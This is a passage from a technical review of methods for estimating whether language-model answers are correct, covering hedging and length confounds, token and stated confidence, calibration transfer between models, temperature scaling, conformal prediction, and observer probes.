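Some signals that seem to measure doubt mostly measure the length of the answer. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, with fewer hedges taken as a good sign, the count had an AUROC of 0.807. Longer texts contain more of most words, so Althoubi then predicted each answer's rank on hedging from its rank on length and kept only the part that length did not explain. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

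For Gemma-3-12B, the same correction lowered AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148. Taken at face value, this means that Gemma's answers with more hedging were more often correct than others of the same length. Althoubi does not explain the result, and it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it. Still, it is another reason not to assume that hedging is related to correctness in the same way in every model.

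*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) finds that hedging carries a little information about whether an answer is correct, beyond its link with length. It measures hedging words per 1,000 characters in the reasoning of several models. On a set of abstract puzzles, the reasoning behind wrong answers contained more of these words, even after a correction for length. On a second task, the difference was too uncertain to interpret. The analysis fits a single effect for all the models together, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds in each one.

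In the October 2026 audit *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa found the same confusion in a score built from token probabilities. The score comes from DeepConf, a method for discarding weak solutions before a vote. At each token, DeepConf averages the negative log-probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates. This average is high when the model is sure of the next token, because the other 19 candidates then have tiny probabilities. DeepConf then averages these values over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest window average as the solution's score.

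Mallappa drew 16 solutions to each of 500 maths problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. On MATH-500, the DeepConf score had an AUROC of 0.585, while ranking the solutions from shortest to longest gave 0.715. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the two were nearly equal at 0.625 and 0.636. With the effect of length removed, the DeepConf score's AUROC fell to 0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, neither distinguishable from chance.

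The lowest-confidence window in a longer solution tends to score lower, even if the model is no less sure overall. This effect is mostly statistical, because token confidence drifts slowly up and down and a longer solution gives it more chances to drift low. Mallappa tested this within single solutions. On MATH-500, the score fell by 0.74 as the portion analyzed grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 after the tokens were shuffled, which keeps their values but removes the slow drift.

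Larger models gave a different result. Braun and colleagues tested DeepConf on their three models, which have roughly 20 times as many parameters. When they compared answers of similar length, DeepConf's AUROC of 0.678 dropped by only 0.018, and the AUROC of average entropy dropped by 0.015. This difference can't be credited entirely to the models, because Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so a score could do well by tracking question difficulty. Mallappa compared solutions to the same question, which rules that out. The audit also had only 31 MATH-500 problems with both right and wrong solutions. Until someone runs both comparisons on the same models, teams should check that token confidence beats a plain token count on their own model before using it.

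### Stated confidence

When models state their confidence as a number, 80% from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another, even though both are expressed as probabilities.

The usual test of such probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p − y)².

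A lower Brier score is better. In the first section, the insurance team had two correct answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong answers with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Their squared distances are 0.01, 0.09, 0.64 and 0.16, which average to a Brier score of 0.225. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. A model gets the best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right, so if that chance is 60%, it should state 60%.

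*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most direct comparison so far, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts the models were unlikely to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

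A Brier score depends on accuracy and ranking as well as calibration, so two models can have similar scores but different calibration. GPT-5 at low effort and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered about 75% of the questions correctly and had Brier scores of 0.141 and 0.149. Their ECEs were 0.078 and 0.141, so Claude's stated probabilities were nearly twice as far from its actual success rates as GPT-5's were from its own.

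The reliability of stated confidence can change between versions of the same product line. Claude Sonnet's Brier score improved from 0.251 in version 4 to 0.183 in 4.5 and 0.145 in 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than either of the older Gemini 2.5 models in the test. Its stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80% and had little relation to whether the answer was right, which makes it a poor guide to which answers are more likely to be right, as well as a poor estimate of how likely each one is.

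Such comparisons usually don show whether two models state different probabilities simply because one is right more often. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with LifeEval, a test in which the true probability is known. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables then give the actual probability for that guess. The 11 models made guesses of similar quality but stated very different confidence in them, as these five show.

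| Model | Average true probability | Average stated confidence | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

In the last column, 0 means that stated confidence falls as fast as the true probability when the question gets harder, and 1 means that it does not fall at all. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averages about 80% whether it has to be right to within one year or twenty, so subtracting 27 points would correct the average but would not help identify its weak answers. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models were also mostly larger and newer, so reasoning may not be the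 whole cause.

Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across their six question sets. A team could not correct for this by subtracting nine points everywhere, because the models were overconfident on hard logic problems, while all except the smallest were underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

Stated confidence also ranks answers less well than token probabilities in at least some models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and found that log-probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. Three of the four models had to answer immediately, so they could not settle on an option by reasoning beforehand. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model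 would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for log-probability.

Neither stated confidence nor token probabilities are always better calibrated. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated for GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, where their five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. On easier benchmarks, they found no consistent difference between the two signals.

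Sometimes a model gives no confidence score that a program can read. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, one rewording of the prompt cut the share of Mistral-7B's replies with a readable score to below 5% on three of five datasets. With other prompts, the share ranged from 29% to 100%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues got no valid reply from GPT-5 Nano 18.7% of the time, but almost always got one from the Claude models. Most of the missing replies were to questions about the wording of books, which several models declined to answer on copyright grounds.

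How a team handles these gaps affects the comparison. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each missing reply as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make a model that mostly declines hard questions look better than it is. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out every combination of model, dataset and prompt for which fewer than 80% of replies were readable. If the insurance team's new model looks better calibrated than the old one, the team should first check that both models gave a number for the same questions.

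## Can a confidence estimator fitted on one model be used on another?

Agreement, token probabilities, length and stated confidence each miss errors that another signal may catch, so engineers often combine several of them into one estimate. A combined estimator fitted on one model usually ranks a new model's answers almost as well as an estimator fitted on the new model would. Its probabilities are much less dependable than its rankings, and a cut-off chosen on the old model may let through far more errors on the new one.

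### From several signals to one probability

The usual way to combine signals is logistic regression. The insurance team would measure each signal on a set of answers that staff have marked right or wrong. It would then subtract each signal's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. If x(1), x(2) and so on are the resulting values, the estimator computes

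s = b + w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + …

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

The sum s is the log-odds that the answer is correct. Fitting means choosing the intercept b and weights w that make the staff's marks most probable.

Suppose the fit gives an intercept of 0.5 and weights of 1.2 for agreement, −0.4 for length and 0.3 for log-probability. For an answer with agreement one standard deviation above average, length half a standard deviation above average and average log-probability, s = 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.5, and the estimated chance that it is correct is 0.82.

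When the team changes model, it can carry over the weights, the intercept, the stored averages and standard deviations, and the cut-off. An error in the intercept doesn't change the ranking, because the intercept adds the same amount to every answer's s. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either, so ranking depends only on the weights' relative sizes. Calibration depends on every number in the formula. For example, if the new model is less accurate and its proper intercept is −0.5, the answer above should score 0.62, but the old formula still gives 0.82 and also overstates the confidence for every other answer.

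It is easy to forget that the stored averages come from the old model. Say the old model's answers averaged 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, and the new model typically writes 4,000. A typical new answer is then six standard deviations above the stored average, so the old code subtracts 2.4 from s, and an answer that is average for the new model in every respect scores 0.13 instead of 0.62. A wrong standard deviation can also disturb the ranking, since it changes how much length counts relative to the other signals. This part is at least easy to correct, because the team can recompute the averages and standard deviations on the new model's answers without marking them.

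### Estimators that kept their ranking

The main early evidence for transfer comes from IBM. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, fitted logistic regressions that need only a model's text. They sampled five replies to the original prompt and five to each of four altered versions, for a total of 25 replies per question. One version was machine-translated into French and back, one had its sentences reordered, one repeated a sentence, and one left out common words such as "the".

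The researchers computed two features from each set of five replies, the number of distinct meanings and the average overlap in wording between replies. For answers of two sentences or more, they also split the answer and measured whether its parts contradicted each other. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which must mislabel some answers.

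The study fitted a separate estimator for each of four models on each of four question sets, using 1,000 questions each time, and then applied each estimator to the other three models' answers on the same question set. The table gives the AUROC of each model's own estimator, with the range for the other three models' estimators in brackets.

| Model that wrote the answers | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA | Natural Questions |
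|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.88 (0.84–0.87) | 0.83 (0.79–0.82) | 0.92 (0.87–0.90) | 0.85 (0.83–0.85) |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.94 (0.91–0.94) | 0.80 (0.80–0.83) | 0.87 (0.79–0.86) | 0.93 (0.90–0.91) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.81 (0.80) | 0.84 (0.78–0.81) | 0.81 (0.78–0.81) | 0.83 (0.81–0.83) |
| GPT-4 | 0.96 (0.94–0.95) | 0.91 (0.89–0.91) | 0.95 (0.92–0.93) | 0.93 (0.91–0.92) |

Across the 48 transfers, using another model's estimator lowered AUROC by about 0.02 on average. The largest drop, 0.08, came from using Llama's CoQA estimator on Flan-UL2.

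A confidence estimator's AUROC can depend more on the model it is used on than on the model it was fitted on. When Pedapati and colleagues tested estimators on summaries of CNN news articles, Pegasus's own estimator had an AUROC of 0.77 and BART's own had 0.57, barely better than chance. When they swapped the two estimators, they again got 0.77 on Pegasus and 0.57 on BART. GPT-4's errors were also easier to detect whichever model's estimator was used, and Mistral's were often harder. The researchers take it as a sign of good transfer that Mistral's estimator often scores higher on other models than on Mistral, but that difference reflects the models more than the estimator. The AUROC a team measured on its old model is therefore a poor predictor of the AUROC it will get on a new one, even if the estimator transfers perfectly.

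The ranking probably carried over because similar features mattered in all the models. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage, the most important feature for all four models was how much the replies overlapped when the passage's sentences were reordered. On TriviaQA and CoQA, it was how much the replies to the unaltered prompt overlapped.

These tests changed the model but kept the question set. Pedapati and colleagues expected transfer between question sets to be harder, partly because some sets supply a passage and others don't. They measured calibration only for estimators used on the model they were fitted on, where ECE was between 0.01 and 0.06 on the four question sets. These values don't indicate what ECE would be after a transfer.

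Refitting an estimator on the new model may not take much work. When the models' own estimators were fitted on 250 marked answers instead of 1,000, their AUROC fell by about 0.03 on average. That made them about as good at ranking as an estimator fitted on 1,000 answers from another model. But even with 250 answers, their ECE was 0.02 to 0.07, so marking a modest number of answers was enough to produce probabilities that a team could use.

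### When the ranking survives and the probabilities don't

Althoubi measured both properties after transferring estimators built from the same six signals as in the previous section. The probe generally has to be refitted for each model family, so only its weight in the formula can be transferred. Althoubi fitted the estimators on MATH-500 and tested them on four other benchmarks, so even an estimator used on its own family was tested on new questions. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

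| Fitted on | Used on Gemma-3 | Used on Olmo-3 | Used on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.819, 0.148 | 0.837, 0.343 | 0.728, 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.813, 0.264 | 0.870, 0.097 | 0.843, 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806, 0.189 | 0.864, 0.097 | 0.843, 0.099 |

Five of the six transferred estimators had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864, at most 0.033 below that of the target family's own estimator. The sixth, fitted on Gemma-3 and used on Qwen3, was 0.115 below Qwen3's own estimator.

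Calibration varied much more. When Althoubi used the Gemma-3 estimator on Olmo-3, its scores were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 points for Olmo-3's own estimator. Yet the Qwen3 estimator had the same ECE on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own, to three decimal places. A team could not have predicted from the source model's results which of these outcomes to expect.

The transfer with the worst calibration did not have the worst ranking. The estimator fitted on Gemma-3 ranked Olmo-3's answers well but gave them badly wrong probabilities. On Qwen3 it ranked answers poorly, though its expected calibration error was slightly lower than on Gemma-3 itself. Teams therefore need to measure both ranking and calibration.

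Differences in the fitted weights may explain the pattern. The weight on agreement was between 0.83 and 1.15 for the four reasoning models, and between 1.31 and 1.97 for the four non-reasoning models. In both sizes of Qwen3, it rose by 70% or more when Althoubi switched reasoning off. The same rise in agreement should therefore move the log-odds further in a non-reasoning model. The two highest ECE values came from applying an estimator fitted on Gemma-3, a non-reasoning model, to Olmo-3, a reasoning model, and the reverse. Qwen3 appears in both modes, which may be why its estimator transferred best. This explanation is a guess, because there were only three families and no test isolated the cause.

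Changing the questions can harm a confidence estimator as much as changing the model. Gemma-3-27B got 90% of its MATH-500 answers right but 46% of its GPQA Diamond answers. An intercept fitted on MATH-500 therefore reflects a base rate far too high for GPQA Diamond, where the fitted combination had an ECE of 0.356 even though the model was the same.

Combining signals also didn't help when the questions changed. On the four benchmarks it was not fitted on, the combination's average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone, and it did worse than agreement in five of the eight models. Pedapati and colleagues' transferred estimators, by contrast, beat the best of seven single signals in 45 of 48 cases, but they were fitted and tested on the same question set, and the altered prompts supplied information that Althoubi's signals lacked. A combined estimator seems worth carrying over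 if the new model will answer the same kind of question. If the questions change too, agreement alone ranks answers about as well and relies on fewer fitted numbers that could be wrong.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Some estimators don't use the model's answer. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) introduces one called MetaUE. A ready-made text encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and a small neural network turns the vector into an uncertainty score. Nobody has to mark answers to train the network, because it learns to predict a quantity computed from the language model's largest logits during generation. The researchers had found this quantity to be a good sign of errors.

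MetaUE gives a prompt the same score regardless of which model answers it. Scores from such an estimator carry over unchanged to a new model, but they are useful there only to the extent that both models get the same questions wrong.

MetaUE was trained on one small model and tested on another, with three sets of questions about conversations, news articles and medical records. A version trained on Gemma4-4B had an AUROC of 0.705 to 0.723 on answers from Qwen3.5-4B, nearly as good as the 0.717 to 0.733 of a version trained on Qwen. The loss was larger in the other direction, where the Qwen version reached 0.576 to 0.675 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.617 to 0.719 for the version trained on Gemma.

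Zhu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how closely the two models' uncertainty matches. But a simple measure of similarity would be the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why transfer lost more in one direction than the other. Gemma's errors seem harder to predict from the prompt, since even its own version of MetaUE did worse than Qwen's. This explains the lower scores on Gemma but not the larger loss.

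The transfer tests covered only ranking. MetaUE's training scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values in the training data, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% probability. A team would still have to choose a new cut-off for each model.

### One number to correct the scale

When the ranking is good and the scale is wrong, a small correction may be enough. Temperature scaling is the simplest one for questions with fixed options. It divides every option's logit by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct options in a marked sample most probable. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence. (This T is separate from the sampling temperature and acts only on the reliability estimate.)

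In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) fitted temperatures for two open 7-billion-parameter models. On 2,816 four-option English exam questions, the best temperature was 8.71 for Qwen2.5 and 3.40 for Jais, a model adapted for Arabic.

To see what that difference means, take a question with two options whose logits differ by 4. The uncorrected probability of the favoured option is

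1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4)) = 0.98.

With Qwen's temperature, the logit gap shrinks to 4 ÷ 8.71 = 0.46 and the probability becomes 0.61. With Jais's temperature, the gap is 4 ÷ 3.40 = 1.18 and the probability is 0.76. The same logits should therefore be read with different confidence in the two models. A team that kept Qwen's temperature after switching to Jais would report 61% instead of 76%, and a team that kept Jais's temperature after switching to Qwen would report 76% instead of 61%.

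The correction worked well when it was fitted on the same model it was applied to. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.388 to 0.068 and Jais's from 0.244 to 0.042. However, it did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Jais's AUROC was only 0.600, and its ECE was low after scaling mostly because nearly every answer received a probability close to the model's overall accuracy.

With two options, temperature scaling cannot change how answers rank by confidence. With more options, it can reorder answers to different questions, because a high temperature gives weak third and fourth options a larger share of the probability. Mariya avoided this by computing AUROC from the gap between the top two options, since temperature does not change how these gaps rank across questions.

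A temperature fitted on one set of questions may not suit another, even for the same model. On a set of Arabic medical questions, the best temperatures rose to 10.90 for Qwen and 5.70 for Jais. AUROC was also lower than on the English questions, so the ranking of the confidence scores was affected as well as their scale. These changes can't be attributed to language alone, because the Arabic questions also differed from the English ones in subject, level and number of options.

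Cut-offs on uncorrected probabilities transfer especially poorly between models. Qwen's confidence was above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Jais's confidence never reached 0.99. A rule that accepts only answers above 0.99 would have accepted many of Qwen's errors and rejected all of Jais's answers, including the correct ones.

### Why a conformal guarantee lapses

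Conformal prediction provides a stronger guarantee than temperature scaling. It produces a set of possible answers rather than a probability for one answer, and the set will contain the correct answer at least, say, 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

For multiple-choice questions, the method starts from a marked sample and gives each question a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely. With m marked questions and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold q is the score in position

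(m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

when the scores run from smallest to largest. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it comes to 0.7. For each new question, the set then contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

The guarantee holds because, when the same model answers a new question of the same kind, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 old ones. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than q, so the correct option is in the set. The guarantee requires only that the old and new scores be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

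That condition no longer holds when the model changes, because the 99 old scores describe how the old model treated correct options and the new score comes from a different model. If the new model gives the correct option a probability below 0.3 on a quarter of the questions, the sets will omit it 25% of the time, although the code still reports a 90% guarantee. The sets can also be larger than they need to be. In either case, the proof doesn't cover the new model. It also stops applying if the questions change while the model stays the same.

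Mariya's study shows that the coverage guarantee holds when engineers set the threshold for each model separately. In all 24 settings tested, the share of sets containing the correct answer was within 0.006 of the target. Mariya didn't move thresholds between models, so the study doesn't measure how far coverage would fall in that case.

Restoring the guarantee doesn't make the sets useful, though. At 90% coverage on the English questions, with temperature-scaled probabilities, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options on average and Jais's contained 86%. Jais's set contained all four options for 55% of the questions. The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions. When Qwen's set contained a single option, that option was correct 86.7% of the time, so a team that acted only on single-option sets would have seen a 13.3% error rate, above the 10% it had allowed for.

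### The cost of checking a cut-off again

Before the insurance team reuses an old cut-off, it can mark a random sample of the new model's answers that score above it. If p is the share of those answers that are correct and E is the margin of error the team will accept, the number it needs for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E².

For an accuracy near 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0009, or about 203 answers. Narrowing the margin to 1 point raises n to about 1,825. n also rises if the new model is less accurate. For an accuracy near 80%, a margin of 3 points requires about 683 answers.

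Those 203 answers establish the error rate above one cut-off and nothing else. If the rate is too high, the team needs marked answers from across the whole range of scores to choose a better one. It need not refit everything. It can keep the old weights, compute s as before, and fit only two new numbers, a and c, in

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + c × s))).

When c is positive, this corrects only the scale and doesn't change the AUROC. If the new model's AUROC is poor, the team also has to refit the weights or look for other signals.

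A team with no time to mark any answers could send a fixed proportion to a person, such as the lowest-scoring fifth, instead of using a fixed cut-off score. That keeps the workload steady from one model to the next, but it doesn't limit the errors among the unchecked answers. In Mariya's English test, 9.8% of the answers in the most confident fifth were wrong for Qwen and 44.8% for Jais.

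## Can one model tell when another is wrong?

One model can often rank another model's answers by reliability, sometimes better than the other model's own confidence does. It needs only the text of the questions and answers, so it works with commercial models that return no token probabilities. The insurance team could run a small open-weight model on its own machines, use it to score the commercial model's answers, and keep using it when the commercial model changes.

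Researchers have built such systems in three ways.

| Design | What the second model processes | What the team fits |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed confidence | The question, which it answers itself | Nothing |
| Correctness model | The question and usually the target's answer | The second model, on answers marked right or wrong |
| Observer probe | The question and the target's answer | A small classifier on the second model's hidden states |

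An observer is a second model that processes the target's text. Borrowed confidence doesn't use an observer, because its second model gets only the question.

### Borrowed confidence

In 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Claude gave users token probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, worked around this by giving the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model. They kept GPT-4's answer and scored it with the probability Llama 2 gave its own answer, even when the two answers differed. If GPT-4 chose B and Llama 2 chose C with a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's B got a score of 0.9. The score therefore indicates whether the question is easy for Llama 2, which is useful only because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

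The study's main measure is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, abbreviated in the paper as AUC. Coverage is the share of answers that a user accepts, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the AUC is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. In the insurance team's example from the first section, the two correct answers scored 0.9 and 0.7, and the two wrong ones scored 0.8 and 0.4. Accuracy is 100% for the top answer alone, 50% for the top two, 67% for the top three and 50% for all four, so the AUC is 67%. Random scores would give 50%, the overall accuracy. This AUC therefore depends heavily on the target's accuracy, and its values can't be compared with AUROC values.

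The table gives averages over 12 question sets.

| Score attached to GPT-4's answers | Area under accuracy–coverage curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.5% | 0.500 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence, combined over several samples | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Mixture of GPT-4's stated confidence and Llama 2's probability | 83.4% | 0.699 |
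| The same mixture, with GPT-4's confidence combined over several samples | 84.6% | 0.741 |

Llama 2's probability gave a larger area than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of the 12 sets, but it hardly improved the average AUROC. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.665 to below 0.55. Much of the gain behind the best result, an area of 84.6%, also came from repeated sampling. Repeatedly sampling GPT-4 alone raised the area from 80.5% to 82.8%, and adding Llama 2 raised it by another 1.8 points.

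Llama 2 was most useful for breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight values in all, so this measure couldn't separate most of its answers. Using Llama 2's probability only to order answers with the same stated confidence brought AUROC to 0.692, nearly as high as the full mixture's. The gain was much larger for GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was close to useless. Its AUROC rose from 0.514 to 0.708.

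Methods that train the second model on answers marked right or wrong have replaced borrowed confidence where such answers are available, but borrowed confidence still has the advantage of not needing them.

### Correctness models

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, collected answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and marked each one right or wrong. They then trained a model to predict the mark from the question and answer, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat the untrained methods in the study, and improvement slowed after about 5,000.

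Most of these models judged their own answers, but Kapoor and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers. Mistral 7B ranked them better than LLaMA-2 7B did after the same kind of training, so the judge doesn't have to be the model that wrote the answer.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one judge on the answer records of many models. They had eight models answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and let them write full responses rather than just a letter. The eight were several sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-8B, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma3-27B. Another model marked the responses using the official answers.

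Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all eight targets' records together. Each training example contained the question, the target's name, its response, and the word "yes" or "no" for whether the response was correct. To score a new response, they gave the judge the same information without the final word and used its probability for "yes" as the reliability estimate. They also trained specialist versions of Qwen3-8B, each on one target's record. The table compares these judges on MMLU questions not in the training data. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

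| Judge | Llama3.1-8B's answers | Gemma3-27B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, stating its confidence | 0.833, 0.161 | 0.725, 0.166 |
| Qwen3-32B, with five similar marked answers in the prompt | 0.862, 0.103 | 0.796, 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on this target's record | 0.857, 0.017 | 0.811, 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all eight records | 0.890, 0.023 | 0.865, 0.029 |

Training improved calibration most. The two trained judges had an ECE of at most 0.037, while the untrained model, though four times as large, was off by about 16 percentage points. The general judge ranked answers better than the specialists for all eight targets, by 0.041 AUROC on average. This lead may come partly from its larger training set, which had about 80,000 marked answers compared with about 10,000 for each specialist.

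Xiao and colleagues tested the judge on two models that were not used in its training. On Phi-3-mini, from a family absent from the training records, the judge had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017. A specialist trained on Phi-3-mini's own record did slightly worse, at 0.853 and 0.026. On Qwen3-32B, the general judge and the specialist had nearly the same AUROC (0.877 and 0.876), and their ECEs were 0.029 and 0.022. Two models are a small sample, and Qwen3-32B is the easier test because it belongs to the same family as one of the eight training targets.

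The judge doesn't depend much on the target's name. Xiao and colleagues removed the name from a version whose only other inputs are the question and the chosen option, and AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. This helps a team with a new model, whose name wouldn't be in the training data of any earlier judge.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the judge's skill carries over better between model families than between datasets. Their results support this for calibration but not for ranking. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, the general judge's ECE rose to 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a specialist trained on TriviaQA, but their AUROCs were nearly identical (0.896 and 0.895). Refitting only the conversion from score to probability, on 5% of the TriviaQA answers (about 700), lowered the general judge's ECE to 0.031. The estimators in the previous section also ranked well,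 but their scores were on the wrong scale.

### Predicting from the question alone

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, use only the question to predict whether a stronger commercial model will answer it correctly. A small open model turns the question into a vector, and a probe on that vector makes the prediction. The researchers trained the probe on questions where they already knew whether the stronger model was right. They tested 15 small models as predictors, with two stronger models as targets, across six benchmarks.

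With Llama3-8B as the predictor, AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU, and larger predictors were not always better. The method did worse on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning, and a probe fitted on one dataset transferred poorly to another.

Like MetaUE in the previous section, this method gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score, which limits its accuracy. In Xiao and colleagues' study, a general judge given both the question and the chosen option predicted correctness about 7 percentage points more accurately than one given only the question. However, a question-only estimate is available before the target has written anything, so the insurance team could send a question with a poor score straight to a person and save the cost of generating an answer.

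### Observer probes

An observer probe runs the target model's finished text through an open-weight observer model and uses a small classifier to turn the observer's hidden states into a score. The observer generates no text, whereas a correctness model gives its judgment as an output token.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes to find fabricated names, dates and citations in long answers. They used five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each name or date in the models' answers as supported or not. Each probe combined a linear classifier near the top of its model with LoRA weights in the layers below, so training also adapted the hidden states that the classifier used.

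The researchers trained each probe on its own model's text and then tested it on text from all five models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. For Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the AUROC on the model's own text was between 0.87 and 0.90, so the loss was small.

Imperfect labels may explain some of the similarity. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 labels, and Claude missed about a fifth of the errors researchers planted in a separate test. All the probes were trained and tested on Claude's labels, so they may have picked up the same labelling habits as well as signals of what is true.

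Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger observers did better on every model's text, and that all the probes did worse on text from larger targets. A small observer may lack the facts needed to confirm what a larger model has written. The larger observers also had more LoRA weights to train, which may explain part of their advantage.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, got similar results with a different kind of probe. They leave the observer's weights unchanged, insert a few extra vectors into its input, and train those vectors together with the classifier. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models as both targets and observers on TriviaQA. Each observer's probe generally did best on that model's own answers, but the best observer for a given target was usually the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

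Mrykhin and Malykh's probes transferred much less well to new datasets. They trained a Gemma 3 probe on two of three datasets (trivia, grade-school maths and medical exams) and tested it on the remaining one. AUROC was between 0.516 and 0.625, although the observer and the target were the same model throughout.

### A probe designed for changing targets

The insurance team's model answers from policy documents, so the team may care most about whether the documents support its answers. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) presents an observer probe that detects claims the supplied passages don't support. The probe doesn't test whether claims are true, so an answer that repeats a mistake in a policy document counts as supported.

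The observer processes the passages, the question and the answer. The method averages the observer's hidden states from a middle layer over the answer's tokens to get one vector. A logistic regression probe, fitted on 15,090 human-annotated answers, uses this vector to estimate the probability that the answer is unsupported. Because the vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries, an unrestricted probe can largely memorize the training answers. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore limited the probe's weights to the 512 directions in which the hidden states vary most. This raised AUROC on new answers from 0.786–0.851 to 0.879–0.894, depending on the observer.

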